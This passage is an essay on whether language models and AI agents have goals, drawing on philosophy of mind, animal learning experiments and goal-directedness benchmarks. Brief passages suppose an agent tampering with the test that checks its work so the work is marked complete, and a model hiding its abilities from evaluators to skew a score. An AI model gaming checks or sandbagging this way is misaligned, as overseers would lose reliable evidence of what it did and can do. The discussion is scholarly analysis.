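Dennett has a scale too, but for him successful prediction is enough to make mental states real. Shevlin hopes scientists will find that human beliefs and language models' beliefs share something more specific than anything they share with a chess computer's states. Biologists similarly study vision across all animals, although vertebrates and insects detect light with different kinds of cell. Shevlin admits that the search could fail and leave us with something like Dennett's view.

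*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling, Shevlin et al., 2025) argues that if a system appears to have a mind, we should take the appearance seriously until we have a good reason not to. The paper applies this to undemanding mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and recommends more caution about consciousness. It treats behaviour as evidence that other evidence can override, and mentions Dennett's theory only in a footnote, as one way to support the inference from appearing to have a mind to having one.

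Unreliable performance is one possible reason to override the evidence. A student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's has probably memorised the answers. Critics say the same about models that fail when someone slightly changes a task. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure counts against an ability only if nothing else explains it equally well. Language models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry", but they receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", not as separate letters. People also make systematic mistakes. Many who are shown a list that includes "bed", "tired" and "dream" but not "sleep" will confidently remember seeing "sleep", and we don't conclude that they have no memory.

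This is a good reply to someone who points to an isolated failure. It works less well if an agent drops its goal whenever someone rewords the instructions, because part of having a goal is pursuing it through such changes. Beliefs and desires are not enough for an intention in Bratman's sense, which also requires commitment to a plan.

### The whole hog

Cappelen and Dever reject all these qualifications. They argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with humans, though they set consciousness aside. Part of their argument runs as follows:

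1. ChatGPT answers our questions, as anyone who uses it can observe.
2. Answering a question is an action.
3. Anything that acts has intentions.
4. Anything that has intentions has the goal of carrying them out.

They think we can simply see that ChatGPT answers questions, much as we recognise minds in one another without first settling the philosophy of mind. Unlike Dennett, they don't offer a theory of what it is to have an intention.

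They consider an embarrassing exchange in which an older version of ChatGPT told them that a man called Dave Yeates had walked across the English Channel in 1975, in about five hours and two minutes. When they asked whether anyone could cross the Channel on foot, it said no. They reply that a mind full of misinformation is still a mind, and that people also say absurd things and contradict themselves.

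The argument seems weakest at its first step. A calculator also answers questions in some sense, but nobody infers that it has intentions. Cappelen and Dever mean a sense that involves understanding, but anyone who doubts that ChatGPT has intentions will also doubt that it answers questions in that sense. The argument does challenge people who accept only part of it. Frankish, for example, accepts that a model believes Balzac married in Berdychiv and says so when asked, but denies that it is telling anyone anything.

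### When a character works all night

Suppose a shop owner tells an AI agent to play Max, an eager assistant who wants the new payment system running by eight in the morning. For ten hours the agent compares suppliers, turns down shortcuts, repairs what breaks and sends emails. By morning, customers are paying through the new system. If someone says that this was only Max's goal, it is unclear what they are denying.

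Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that once role play has real effects, the line between playing at acting for oneself and really doing so "starts to look a little moot". Their best answer is that their denial is about the model behind Max. With a different prompt, the same model would work just as hard for a rival shop, so we shouldn't expect it to have Max's goal when it plays someone else. This claim could be false. If training had given the model an aim that it pursued in every role, that aim wouldn't belong only to a character. But even if the claim is true, the agent could still have had a goal that night.

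Mallory could say that Max and the meanings of his emails are fictional, although the changes to the database are real. Make-believe may explain why the owner reads the emails as Max's, but it can't explain why the agent turned down a shortcut. Since Mallory's theory is only about words, he can accept that the software had a goal but deny that its messages expressed one.

Frankish could give a more interesting answer, that the agent wanted only to do well at a game and the payment system was a means to that. The difference would matter if the agent could get its work marked as complete by tampering with the test that checks payments. It would have a reason to tamper if it wanted only to do well at the game and the mark was its score, but not if it wanted customers to be able to pay. In both cases it would have a real goal, and the dispute would be about which goal it had.

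Shevlin, like Grzankowski and colleagues, needn't deny much, and can say that the agent wanted the system to work without supposing that failure would have upset it. Cappelen and Dever would say that there is nothing to deny, and that if the agent was playing Max, it also intended to stay in character.

Calling the goal Max's may therefore indicate how long the goal will last or what further goal it serves, but it doesn't show that the agent had no goal. If the agent also kept to its decisions and reconsidered them only for good reasons, the label is no reason to deny that it had intentions in Bratman's sense.

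### A politician in character

Suppose a politician who has built his career on playing a hothead storms out of trade talks in front of the cameras. There is certainly an actor behind this role, with his own beliefs and desires, whereas Shanahan and colleagues deny that there is one behind a language model's roles. If we say that the anger belongs to the politician's persona, we deny that anger moved him, but not that he meant to walk out. He may have done it to win votes, and we could look for evidence of this by checking whether he behaves the same way in talks that nobody will hear about.

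The other views are also easier to apply to him. Mallory's make-believe might describe supporters who know that the temper is an act and enjoy it anyway, though the politician's words would still have their ordinary meaning. Grzankowski and colleagues would presumably accept the anger as real until contrary evidence appeared, such as a report from an aide who had watched him rehearse it. Frankish remarks that even people who are bullshitting usually have some goal. Cappelen and Dever's objection to role play in machines is true of the politician, because keeping up a character takes planning. Evidence that a leader is performing is therefore evidence that he has intentions, so it fits awkwardly with the black-box view.

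If he also behaves like a hothead in private for years, it becomes hard to tell the persona's goals from his own. Some of what he does in character also commits him, whatever he feels. If he signs a tariff order to look tough, knowing what it is, he has intentionally imposed a tariff, and importers will have to pay it even if he later says he was acting. That explanation may correct our view of his reason for signing.

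## Whether trial-and-error learning leaves room for goals

The politician who plays a hothead may have found his act by trial and error, shouting at a few opponents early in his career and carrying on because crowds liked it. Burton would say that such a history leaves no "why" to recover. But feedback can either make a learner more likely to repeat whatever worked or teach the learner what the behaviour brings about, and someone who has learned the latter can act for the sake of that result. Psychologists can test which kind of learning has occurred in a rat.

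### Spoiling the reward

A hungry rat may press a lever because it wants the food and expects pressing to produce it. It may also press because food followed earlier presses and strengthened the response, as the law of effect describes, in which case it needn't expect anything. As long as the rat still wants the food, nobody can tell which explanation is right by watching it press.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, therefore tested whether rats would press a lever less after coming to dislike the food it had produced. They trained hungry rats to press the lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. Then they taught some of the rats to dislike the food they had worked for and others to dislike the free food. Experimenters often do this by pairing the food with an injection that makes the rat ill.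 Finally, the rats got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced anything. The rats that had learned to dislike the food they worked for pressed less than those that had learned to dislike the free food.

This comparison rules out some simpler explanations. Both groups had learned to dislike a food, and later tests showed the aversions were about equally strong, so the first group hadn't simply lost its appetite. No food arrived during the test, so the rats couldn't have learned there that pressing now led to something nasty. They had learned separately that the lever brings this food and that this food is nasty, and they combined the two.

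Both lessons came from past consequences, as a follower of Skinner can point out, but that doesn't help Burton. Trial and error taught the rats what the lever does, and they used this knowledge to cope with a change that no reward for pressing had prepared them for. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, explain that an animal should respond this way only if it knows that the action produces the outcome and can judge the outcome by its current needs. That knowledge and judgement are close to the belief and favourable attitude that make up a reason on Davidson's account. The rats' response is good evidence of a goal, though it doesn't show the commitment to a plan that Bratman requires for an intention.

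The following year, Adams reported that rats with much more practice kept pressing for the spoiled food, so their pressing had become a habit. Habits still respond to results. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to their food pressed as much as other rats while no food arrived, but less than the others once pressing produced the food again, so they had to experience the bad outcome before they changed.

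The test isn't infallible. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk psychology won't go away*, deny that any single experiment can definitively refute the claim that an animal acts on beliefs and desires. A rat that keeps pressing might, for instance, expect some other food this time. They therefore claim that their criteria for intentional action are useful in practice, not that they are logically conclusive. That seems reasonable, as long as researchers don't explain away every failed test by attributing a new expectation to the rat.

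### What sort of practice makes a habit

The amount of practice matters less than Adams's result suggests. In *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*, Rescorla and Colwill (1985) found that rats still adjusted after a great deal of practice. Dickinson came to think that the important factor is whether the animal still experiences a connection between how it behaves and how much it gets. A new rat varies how fast it presses, so it can learn that pressing faster brings more food. An experienced rat presses steadily and gets food steadily, so it no longer sees what happens when it slows down.

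Human activities also differ in whether extra effort brings extra reward. Someone paid for each shirt she sews can see every day that sewing more earns her more, while someone waiting for a letter gets the same post however often she checks the box. On Dickinson's account, checking the box should become a habit sooner than sewing.

Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reviews experiments suggesting that the predictability of the reward also matters. Rats could earn food only while a tone was sounding. When about half the tones brought food, the rats' lever-pressing was still goal-directed after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, although other methods can produce a habit after about 360. When every tone brought food, a habit formed. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once they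 can be sure of the reward. This can't be the whole explanation, because when the signal was the lever sliding into the box, a habit formed whether or not every signal brought food. He also reports that an unexpected reward or a move to new surroundings can make habitual behaviour goal-directed again.

If people are like rats in this respect, O'Neil's account of Trump's rallies fits habit less well than it first appears to. A performer who can't be sure which lines will get a cheer has to keep paying attention to the crowd, while a line that gets a roar every night is more likely to become a habit.

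That is speculative, partly because psychologists have had great trouble producing habits in people. De Wit and colleagues tried five times. In one experiment, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, some with 6 practice trials and others with 99. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students it would get no more shocks, so only habit should have made anyone keep pressing that pedal. The extra practice didn't produce stronger habits in this experiment or in the other four, two of which repeated the only published study to have found such an effect in people.

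Twenty years of campaigning provides far more practice than ninety-nine trials, so politicians may well have habits that a laboratory can't produce in an afternoon. But we can't infer a habit from repetition alone. De Wit and colleagues add that a person who fails this kind of test may just be bad at adjusting to a changed goal, without having an especially strong habit.

### Learning with and without a model

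Researchers who build learning machines draw much the same distinction. A learner without a model of the world stores a value for each option, which is a running estimate of how well that option pays. After each choice, it moves the stored value a little towards the reward it has just received:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

A trial-and-error learner without a model doesn't store what an option leads to or why choosing it was rewarded. A learner with a model records which outcomes each option tends to produce and what each outcome is worth. It is a planner because it uses this record to work out an option's value when it has to choose.

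Suppose that both kinds of learner value option A at 0.9 and option B at 0.4, and always take the option with the higher value. The learning rate is 0.1. One morning, A's reward falls to zero. With no reward, the formula takes a tenth off the stored value each time, so the learner without a model sees A's value fall as follows:

| Unrewarded choices of A | Stored value of A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
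| 1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.39 |

The trial-and-error learner chooses A eight times without reward before it tries B. If someone tells the planner about the change, it sets the value of A's outcome to zero, finds that B is now better and switches at once.

Quick adjustment isn't enough to identify a planner. With a learning rate of 0.6, the learner without a model would switch after one unrewarded choice of A, because A's value would fall to 0.36, but it couldn't switch before then. The planner loses most of its advantage if it has to discover from experience that A no longer brings a reward. This is why Adams and Dickinson spoiled the food away from the lever and then withheld it during the test. The rats had information about the outcome but no new experience of what pressing led to.

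The planner may also have built its model by trial and error. It could have tried A and B hundreds of times and recorded what followed. Its history of choices and rewards could then be identical to the other learner's. An observer couldn't tell from that history alone which of them would keep choosing A.

But a learner without a model can seem far-sighted without planning, because it can attach value to a situation that good things have tended to follow. An ape might then hang on to an object that usually comes before food, without thinking ahead to the meal. *What can associative learning do for planning?* simulates a learner of roughly this kind in two well-known studies, one of orangutans and bonobos and one of ravens, and reproduces key patterns in the animals' apparent planning. The paper concludes only that we can't rule out this explanation, but that is enough to show that foresight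 has to be tested for separately.

### People do both

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, devised a test that doesn't require making food unappealing. Seventeen people played 201 rounds of a game with two steps. At the first step they chose between two symbols. One led to a screen of one colour, say green, 70% of the time and to a blue screen the other 30%, and the other symbol had the opposite odds. At the second step they chose between two more symbols on the coloured screen, each with some chance of paying money. Those chances drifted slowly throughout the game, so the players had to keep learning.

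Rounds with an unusual outcome help distinguish a planner from a learner without a model. Suppose a player picks the symbol that usually leads to green, but lands on blue and wins money there. A learner without a model is then more likely to pick the same symbol again because it won money, while a planner is more likely to pick the other symbol because it leads to blue more often. For example, if the win raises the planner's estimate of blue by 0.2, the value of the symbol she picked rises by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, while the value of the other symbol rises by 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.

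| Last round | A learner without a model tends to | A planner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Usual colour, money | Repeat the first choice | Repeat it |
| Usual colour, no money | Switch | Switch |
| Unusual colour, money | Repeat | Switch |
| Unusual colour, no money | Switch | Repeat |

The players' choices showed signs of both learning without a model and planning. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as learning without a model predicts, but the effect also depended on whether they had reached the screen by the usual route, as planning predicts. Daw and colleagues then fitted a formula that mixes the two kinds of value. The median weights were 61% for learning without a model and 39% for planning, though they varied a good deal between players.

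They also scanned the players' brains. Signals in the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, reflected both kinds of value, although many researchers had assumed that these signals came from a separate system that learns without a model. In players whose choices showed more planning, the signals also reflected more planning. So even the region that researchers most associated with simple reinforcement seems to use information about how the task works.

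The 39% doesn't measure how much people plan in general. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports simulations in which planning earned no more money in this game than learning without a model, so the players had little incentive to plan. Researchers have since used a version that rewards planning better, as *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes. The result still shows that one person can plan and learn without a model in the same game, on the same choice. If that is also true outside the laboratory, asking whether a politician is acting on instinct or pursuing a goal is often a badly framed question, because he could be doing both. He might be drawn to a line because it won applause last week and also because he expects it to work tonight.

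### Which outcomes are intended

Someone who is clearly pursuing a goal may intend only some of the results of her behaviour. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test for which results are intended. An agent intended to cause an outcome by its action if some alternative action would have been just as good for the agent had the outcome been guaranteed under that alternative. For example, Alice waters her plants. If they were going to grow anyway, not watering them would suit her just as well, so she intends to make them grow by watering them.

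We can write the basic condition as follows, where *a* is the action the agent took, *a′* an alternative and *o* the outcome:

expected value of *a* ≤ expected value of *a′* if *o* happens anyway

In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the insurance pays £20,000 and the garage is worth £12,000 to him, so burning it leaves him £8,000 better off. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, he would leave the garage alone and be £20,000 better off. He therefore intends to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still burn the garage, because leaving it alone would gain him nothing. Destroying the car is therefore a side effect that he foresees but doesn't intend.

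The definition counts means as intended, but not side effects. A robot that has to fetch coffee needs beans. If somebody had already supplied them, the robot could skip that step, so getting the beans counts as intended, even though the robot only needs them for the coffee.

The test is harder to apply to people who act for several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help others, to look good and to reduce her tax, but none of these alone would be enough. Suppose giving costs her 7 units and each benefit is worth 5, so she comes out 8 ahead. If one benefit were certain anyway, keeping her money would be worth only 5, and she would still give. If two were certain, keeping it would be worth 10, and she wouldn't. Ward and colleagues therefore let a set of outcomes pass the test together, provided that no smaller part of the set would pass. Each of Alice's three benefits belongs to such a set,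 but the charity's newsletter, which she also receives and doesn't care about, does not.

In their rat experiments, Adams and Dickinson made the outcome of an action worthless, while Ward and colleagues' test is to suppose that the outcome will happen anyway. In either case, someone acting for the sake of the outcome should lose interest in the action. We could apply the same test to a politician who insults a moderator by supposing that every channel was certain to lead with him that evening whatever he did. If he wouldn't have insulted the moderator then, he did it for the coverage. If he still would have, he may have some other aim, or it may be a habit.

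The definition depends on what the agent believes and values, which is hard to find out. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which an observer holds the outcome fixed and watches whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always adapts in the best way and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so, conditions that real systems meet only roughly.

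They apply the behavioural version to two programs that learned by trial and error to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through obstacles to a coin. The first had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the program carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for what it did. The second had trained with the coin in many different places. When the coin was in front of it, it no longer headed for the end of the level, and on this definition it had intended to get the coin.

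This result is useful for the dispute about Burton because both programs had learned from rewards for reaching coins. They differed in the variety of situations in which they learned. In the first program's training, going right and getting the coin always came together, so it could not learn which of them mattered. It was somewhat like Dickinson's practised rat, which no longer sees its behaviour and its reward vary.

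Given enough time to relearn, the learner in the example with options A and B would also stop choosing an option that was no longer worthwhile. If we let a system retrain after every change, almost anything that learns from feedback will seem to intend the outcomes that feedback rewards. So to find out what a system is aiming at now, an observer should look at what it does after a change but before it relearns.

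Language models respond to changes in the prompt without retraining, and Ward and colleagues tried the test on GPT-4. They told it to get a user to say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but not if the user had mentioned an apple. On this test, GPT-4 intended to get the user to say "banana" and not "apple".

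The test worked less well in another trial, in which GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, since it stopped once he had no need to learn. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or it may have known all along but given more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful once the explosive was named. Either way, the added sentence changed more than the one outcome it was meant to guarantee. The question about the politician could have the same problem, because being certain of leading the news might also improve his mood.

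### Experimenting with means and with ends

In May 1932, during the Great Depression, Franklin Roosevelt told an audience at Oglethorpe University that the country needed "bold, persistent experimentation". He advised trying a method, admitting frankly if it failed, and trying another. This is trial and error, but Roosevelt clearly had a goal, which was to get people out of poverty and back to work. He experimented with methods and used that goal to judge whether they had failed. In the same speech, he warned against confusing objectives with methods.

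Trial and error over ends would instead mean keeping a policy and changing its purpose. Suppose a governor launches a building programme to create jobs. Unemployment doesn't fall, but the new bridges look good in photographs, so he announces that the programme was about national pride and plans more bridges. When that appeal loses support in the polls, he says the bridges are for defence.

A leader who picks whichever purpose polls best may still have a fixed goal at a higher level. He wants to be popular, and adopting national pride as a purpose is one of the means he tries. In O'Neil's account, Trump changes his positions but never his aim of not being boring. If Trump's criteria of success fluctuate too, as Burton says, there may be no lasting goal behind the experiments. But a record of abandoned policies isn't enough to show that, since Roosevelt also abandoned policies while keeping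 his goals.

How someone responds to failure is better evidence. A person who is experimenting with means changes the method and can say what the old one failed to achieve. If they are experimenting with ends, they keep the method, or change it for no stated reason, and find something else that the original method achieved. Politicians have a motive to redescribe their failures in public, so the best evidence would come from what they say and do in private.

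People often settle their means and ends together, as the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959). In Lindblom's account, officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the current one, choose, see what happens and choose again. Textbooks of his time recommended that officials first list their values in order of importance and then look for the policy that served them best, but he thought nobody could do this for a complicated problem. An official may not know how much inflation she would generally accept in exchange for more jobs. But if one budget offers slightly more jobs and another slightly lower inflation, she can choose between them, and in doing so she partly decides what she wants.

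Lindblom's official has an intention, even though she couldn't have stated the goal behind it a week earlier. Unlike Roosevelt, she had no settled end by which to judge the budgets beforehand, but she chose this one for the sake of the jobs and, unlike a black box, could say so. Bratman would expect her to work out how to put it into practice and to turn down proposals that conflict with it. It would be a mistake to look for a master plan that explains all her budgets, or to conclude from its absence that she had no reason for any of them.

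Lindblom also noticed that people can agree on a policy without agreeing on what it is for. In his example, liberals in Congress supported wider old-age insurance to strengthen federal welfare programmes, while conservatives supported it to weaken the unions' demands for private pensions. Congress as a whole may have had no single goal, although each member had one.

### Success without purpose

So far, the learner has tried things and kept what worked. Selection can also act on a population in which nobody learns. In "Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory" (1950), the economist Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers setting out from Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so after a while only the travellers on that road are still driving. An observer might well call them wise and far-sighted, though they were merely lucky.

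Economists commonly assumed that firms maximise profit, and critics replied that managers don't know enough about the future to do so. Alchian answered that economists can often predict which kinds of firm will survive without assuming that managers know what they are doing, because competition removes the firms whose practices happen to lose money. He didn't deny that managers have purposes, imitate successful rivals and experiment, but he claimed that the survivors' success doesn't depend on these things.

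The same caution applies to anyone we notice because he won. If hundreds of politicians each have a fixed manner and voters promote the few whose manner suits the moment, those few will look like skilled strategists, even if none of them chose his manner for its effect or changed it in response to a crowd. In that case, O'Neil's explanation and the hidden-strategy explanation would both be wrong, because both depend on the winner having adapted to his audience.

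Ward and colleagues give a similar example, in which a video app scores points for each hour a user watches, and the user falls asleep with the app running. The app still gets its points, but under their definition of intention, it didn't intend to get them this way, because the user would have slept through whatever it showed.

To find out whether one of Alchian's travellers was lucky or sensible, we would have to change something while he is still driving. If he hears a reliable radio report that the petrol stations have moved to the next road, he will turn off if he chose his route for the petrol and keep going if he never thought about petrol.

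## How researchers test whether an AI system has a goal

The traveller is easy to test because we already suspect he wants petrol. Researchers may not know which goal to test an AI system for, or whether it has one. Some have therefore tried to turn Dennett's intentional stance into a measure of how well a goal explains a system's behaviour.

### An agent or a device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system. A "device" description lists what the system does in response to each input. An "agent" description names a goal and assumes that the system pursues it fairly well. The device description suits a falling stone better, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the curve of its path. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat the room when it's cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.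 One part of AlphaGo can play well by reacting to each position without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues still think it counts as an agent, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its weights.

They choose between the descriptions with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The observer starts by treating the two as equally likely, then asks how probable each of them made the behaviour:

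P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

If the behaviour had a probability of 3 in 1,000 under the agent description and 1 in 1,000 under the device description, the probability that the system is an agent would be 75%. The first figure is an average over many possible goals, and the second over many possible sets of rules. An observer gains little by inventing a goal that fits the behaviour perfectly after seeing it, because that goal is only one of many in the average.

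Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that they steered around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle was a device, it could be following any of more than 100 trillion tables of rules, each of which set its next move according to its last move and what was in front of it. If it was an agent, it was heading for one of the balloons and could sometimes make mistakes. The odds below follow from the figures they report.

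| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | Over 30 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The slow journey still counts as an agent's because that balloon was hard to reach, which made up for the detours. The last row shows a weakness of the method. Neither description fits random movement, but the device description fits it less badly, so a high probability of being a device doesn't mean anyone has found the rules the system follows.

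In another run, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device description did better than an agent description with any single fixed goal. But when Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to change its goal occasionally, the agent description did much better. Each change of goal makes the behaviour less probable under the agent description, so an observer can't use such changes to explain everything. Burton says that Trump's criteria of success fluctuate, but he applies no similar penalty for each change.

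The triangle that followed the walls could be described as wanting to avoid them, but Orseau and colleagues think this description loses its appeal once we know that the rule "turn right at a wall" explains the behaviour. They are probably right, but the odds they calculated can't show that the triangle lacked this goal, because avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals they included.

### How much a goal helps with prediction

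*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to calculate the degree to which a system is goal-directed. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

The observer doesn't know in advance how good the system is at pursuing the goal. She therefore considers every possible level of success and, for each one, takes the most random behaviour that would achieve it. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its success rate. She then keeps whichever of these behaviours best predicts the real one:

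MEG = max over *q* of E[ Σ ( log *q*(choice | situation) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

Here *q* is one of the predicted behaviours, *n* is the number of options, Σ adds up the system's choices and E averages over what it actually does.

Suppose a mouse finds cheese to its left or right equally often and turns towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction that assumes the mouse wants cheese gives that turn a probability of 0.8, while a random guess gives it 0.5. The first prediction does better by log₂(0.8/0.5), or 0.68 bits, when the mouse turns towards the cheese, and worse by 1.32 bits when it turns away. The average gain is 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32, or about 0.28 bits, out of a possible 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so they give the same result as 0.19 out of 0.69.

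| How often the mouse turns towards the cheese | MEG, in bits |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.28 |
| 0% | 1 |

A mouse that reliably avoids cheese scores as high as one that reliably finds it, because neither behavior is likely to be accidental. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who objects to this can make the score for avoidance negative.

MacDermott and colleagues also tested programs that had to cross a windy grid to a goal beside a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the programs' score for having the goal of reaching it fell, even though each program still played as well as possible. The score fell because success is weaker evidence of aiming at a goal when there are more ways to succeed. By the same reasoning, a politician's success in getting talked about is weak evidence that he aimed for it if almost anything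 he did would have got him talked about. When the researchers instead searched for the goal that best explained the programs' moves, the score stayed high, because the programs had headed for the nearest goal square.

The measure can't always separate means from ends. Suppose an AI agent runs a shop and its choices are connected with next week's sales only through tonight's stock. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the agent must then score at least as high for controlling the stock as for controlling the sales. Researchers can therefore look for a long-range goal in its early effects. But a high score for controlling the stock doesn't show whether the agent wants a full stockroom as an end in itself.

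The score also depends on which outcomes researchers choose to measure. Any system that always responds to a situation in the same way gets a perfect score for producing its own output, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would be pointless. A low score may only mean that nobody thought of the right goal. Scores also apply only to the situations that researchers measured. The CoinRun program that always ran to the end of the level would have scored well for collecting coins only in levels where the coin was at the end.

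MacDermott and colleagues add that they can't calculate MEG from observations alone, because they need to run different behaviours in the same environment. Researchers can do this with a program in a simulated grid, but not with a president.

### Ability and effort

A mouse with a poor sense of smell will score low on MEG however much it wants cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a system's result with the best result its own abilities allow:

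goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

If a system earns 7 points on a task where acting at random would earn 2 and fully using its abilities would earn 10, its score is (7 − 2) / (10 − 2), or 0.625. A weak system that fully uses its abilities scores 1, much higher than a strong system that uses little of its ability.

The difficulty is finding out how well a system's abilities allow it to perform. Everitt and colleagues gave language models toy blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high and asked them, for example, to build the tallest possible tower out of two. The models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement contained a random error. In a separate test, the researchers asked each model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its error. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that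 size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of this builder's towers was the best result the model's abilities allowed.

The researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in the spring of 2025, and most didn't make full use of their abilities. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it took no more and didn't build the best towers.

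Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. In one task, a model had to plan and build two towers of roughly equal height while the researchers' program replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted distracting passages from Wikipedia. No model did this perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high because they built about as well as they had in a separate building test. GPT-4o scored lower because it had been almost perfect in the separate test but did no better than the others on the full task.

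The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a stable trait of each model. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

A low score doesn't show that a model has no goal. Everitt and colleagues measured only how far each model pursued the goal in its instructions, and they note that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly. A model that measured each block once might have been pursuing one of those goals efficiently.

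A high score can also be wrong, because a model may not try its hardest in the separate tests either. If full effort in the example above would have earned 12 points instead of 10, the true score is 0.5, not 0.625. A system that hid its abilities from the researchers would therefore look more committed to its task than it was. The results also provide little evidence about newer models that reason at length before they act. Everitt and colleagues tried some, but these models were hard to evaluate because they often made up the environment's responses.

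### Reading a model's map

A system can also fail at a goal it has because it is wrong about its surroundings, just as someone who wants to catch a train can walk to the wrong platform. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to allow for such mistakes by decoding what a model represents about its surroundings.

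Researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move one step at a time toward a goal in grids with walls. The model received the whole grid as text. It chose a best available move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids (7 squares wide) and 78.7% of the time on the largest (15 squares wide). It always chose a best move on grids without internal walls, but did so only 66.6% of the time on the most maze-like ones. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, as we would expect if the model was responding to the goal's location rather than to a familiar layout.

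Arghal and colleagues then added a key to the grid. When the model needed the key to unlock a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, the model still pursued its goal but was easily distracted by the key. It picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its bad moves took it towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games.

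To find out what the model represented, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to predict from its internal activity what was in each square. The probe was right about 70% of the time or a little more, and it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, though it was worse at finding walls. The researchers then worked out which moves would have been best if the probe's map were correct. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were among them. So were 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid. The researchers conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

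That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. About 87% of the model's moves, averaged in the same way, were best moves on the real grid, so the real grid predicted its behaviour better than its supposed beliefs did. With only four possible moves, some bad ones will fit an inaccurate map by luck. Arghal and colleagues got better predictions by allowing for several possible positions of the model and the goal, but this also makes more moves count as correct, so some improvement was inevitable.

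The researchers also found some signs of planning. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, a second probe predicted its next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. After the reasoning, a probe was better at predicting the next move (66.5%, up from 41.5%) but worse at predicting longer sequences.

Neither result shows that the map or the plan caused the moves. The researchers could change the model's choices by altering its internal activity, but only if they altered every layer at once and did so at certain points in the text. A representationalist would want evidence that changing the represented position of the goal reliably changes where the model goes.

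### What the scores measure

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well the researchers' chosen formal model fits a system. They illustrate this with variations on the mouse-and-cheese example.

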